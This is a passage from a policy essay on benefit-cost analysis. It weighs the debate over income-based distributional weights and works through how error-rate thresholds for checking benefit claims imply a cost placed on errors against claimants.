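*C_u* is the hardest number to defend. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that government analysts can weight costs by income, and that omitting the weights biases results against poorer people. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, replies that nobody can objectively measure how much more a dollar is worth to one person than to another. Surveys of life satisfaction, for example, work only if everyone means the same thing by a 7 out of 10. Hammitt concludes that the choice of weights is a matter of judgement. Older people would probably get smaller weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left, and many benefit agencies would find that hard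 to accept.

US government guidance from 2023 supported using weights, but the government revoked it in 2025 and restored guidance from 2003 that doesn't endorse them.

The case for checking doesn't depend much on which weight an agency chooses, though Hammitt is right that the weights require judgement. With no extra weight for poverty, the average error against a claimant costs $200, and the tolerable error rate is 3.8 percent. A weight of 2 lowers that rate to 2.2 percent, and a weight of 2.8 lowers it to 1.6 percent. Counting the claimant's money and time at all has a larger effect, lowering the rate from 16.7 to 3.8 percent.

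Any threshold an agency chooses implies a price for errors against claimants, even if the agency never sets one. If a check costs $5, an error in the claimant's favour costs $60, and errors are equally likely in both directions, a 5 percent threshold makes sense only if the average error against a claimant costs her $140. A 10 percent threshold implies $40, less than Denise lost in wages on the morning she went to the office to correct the agency's mistake.
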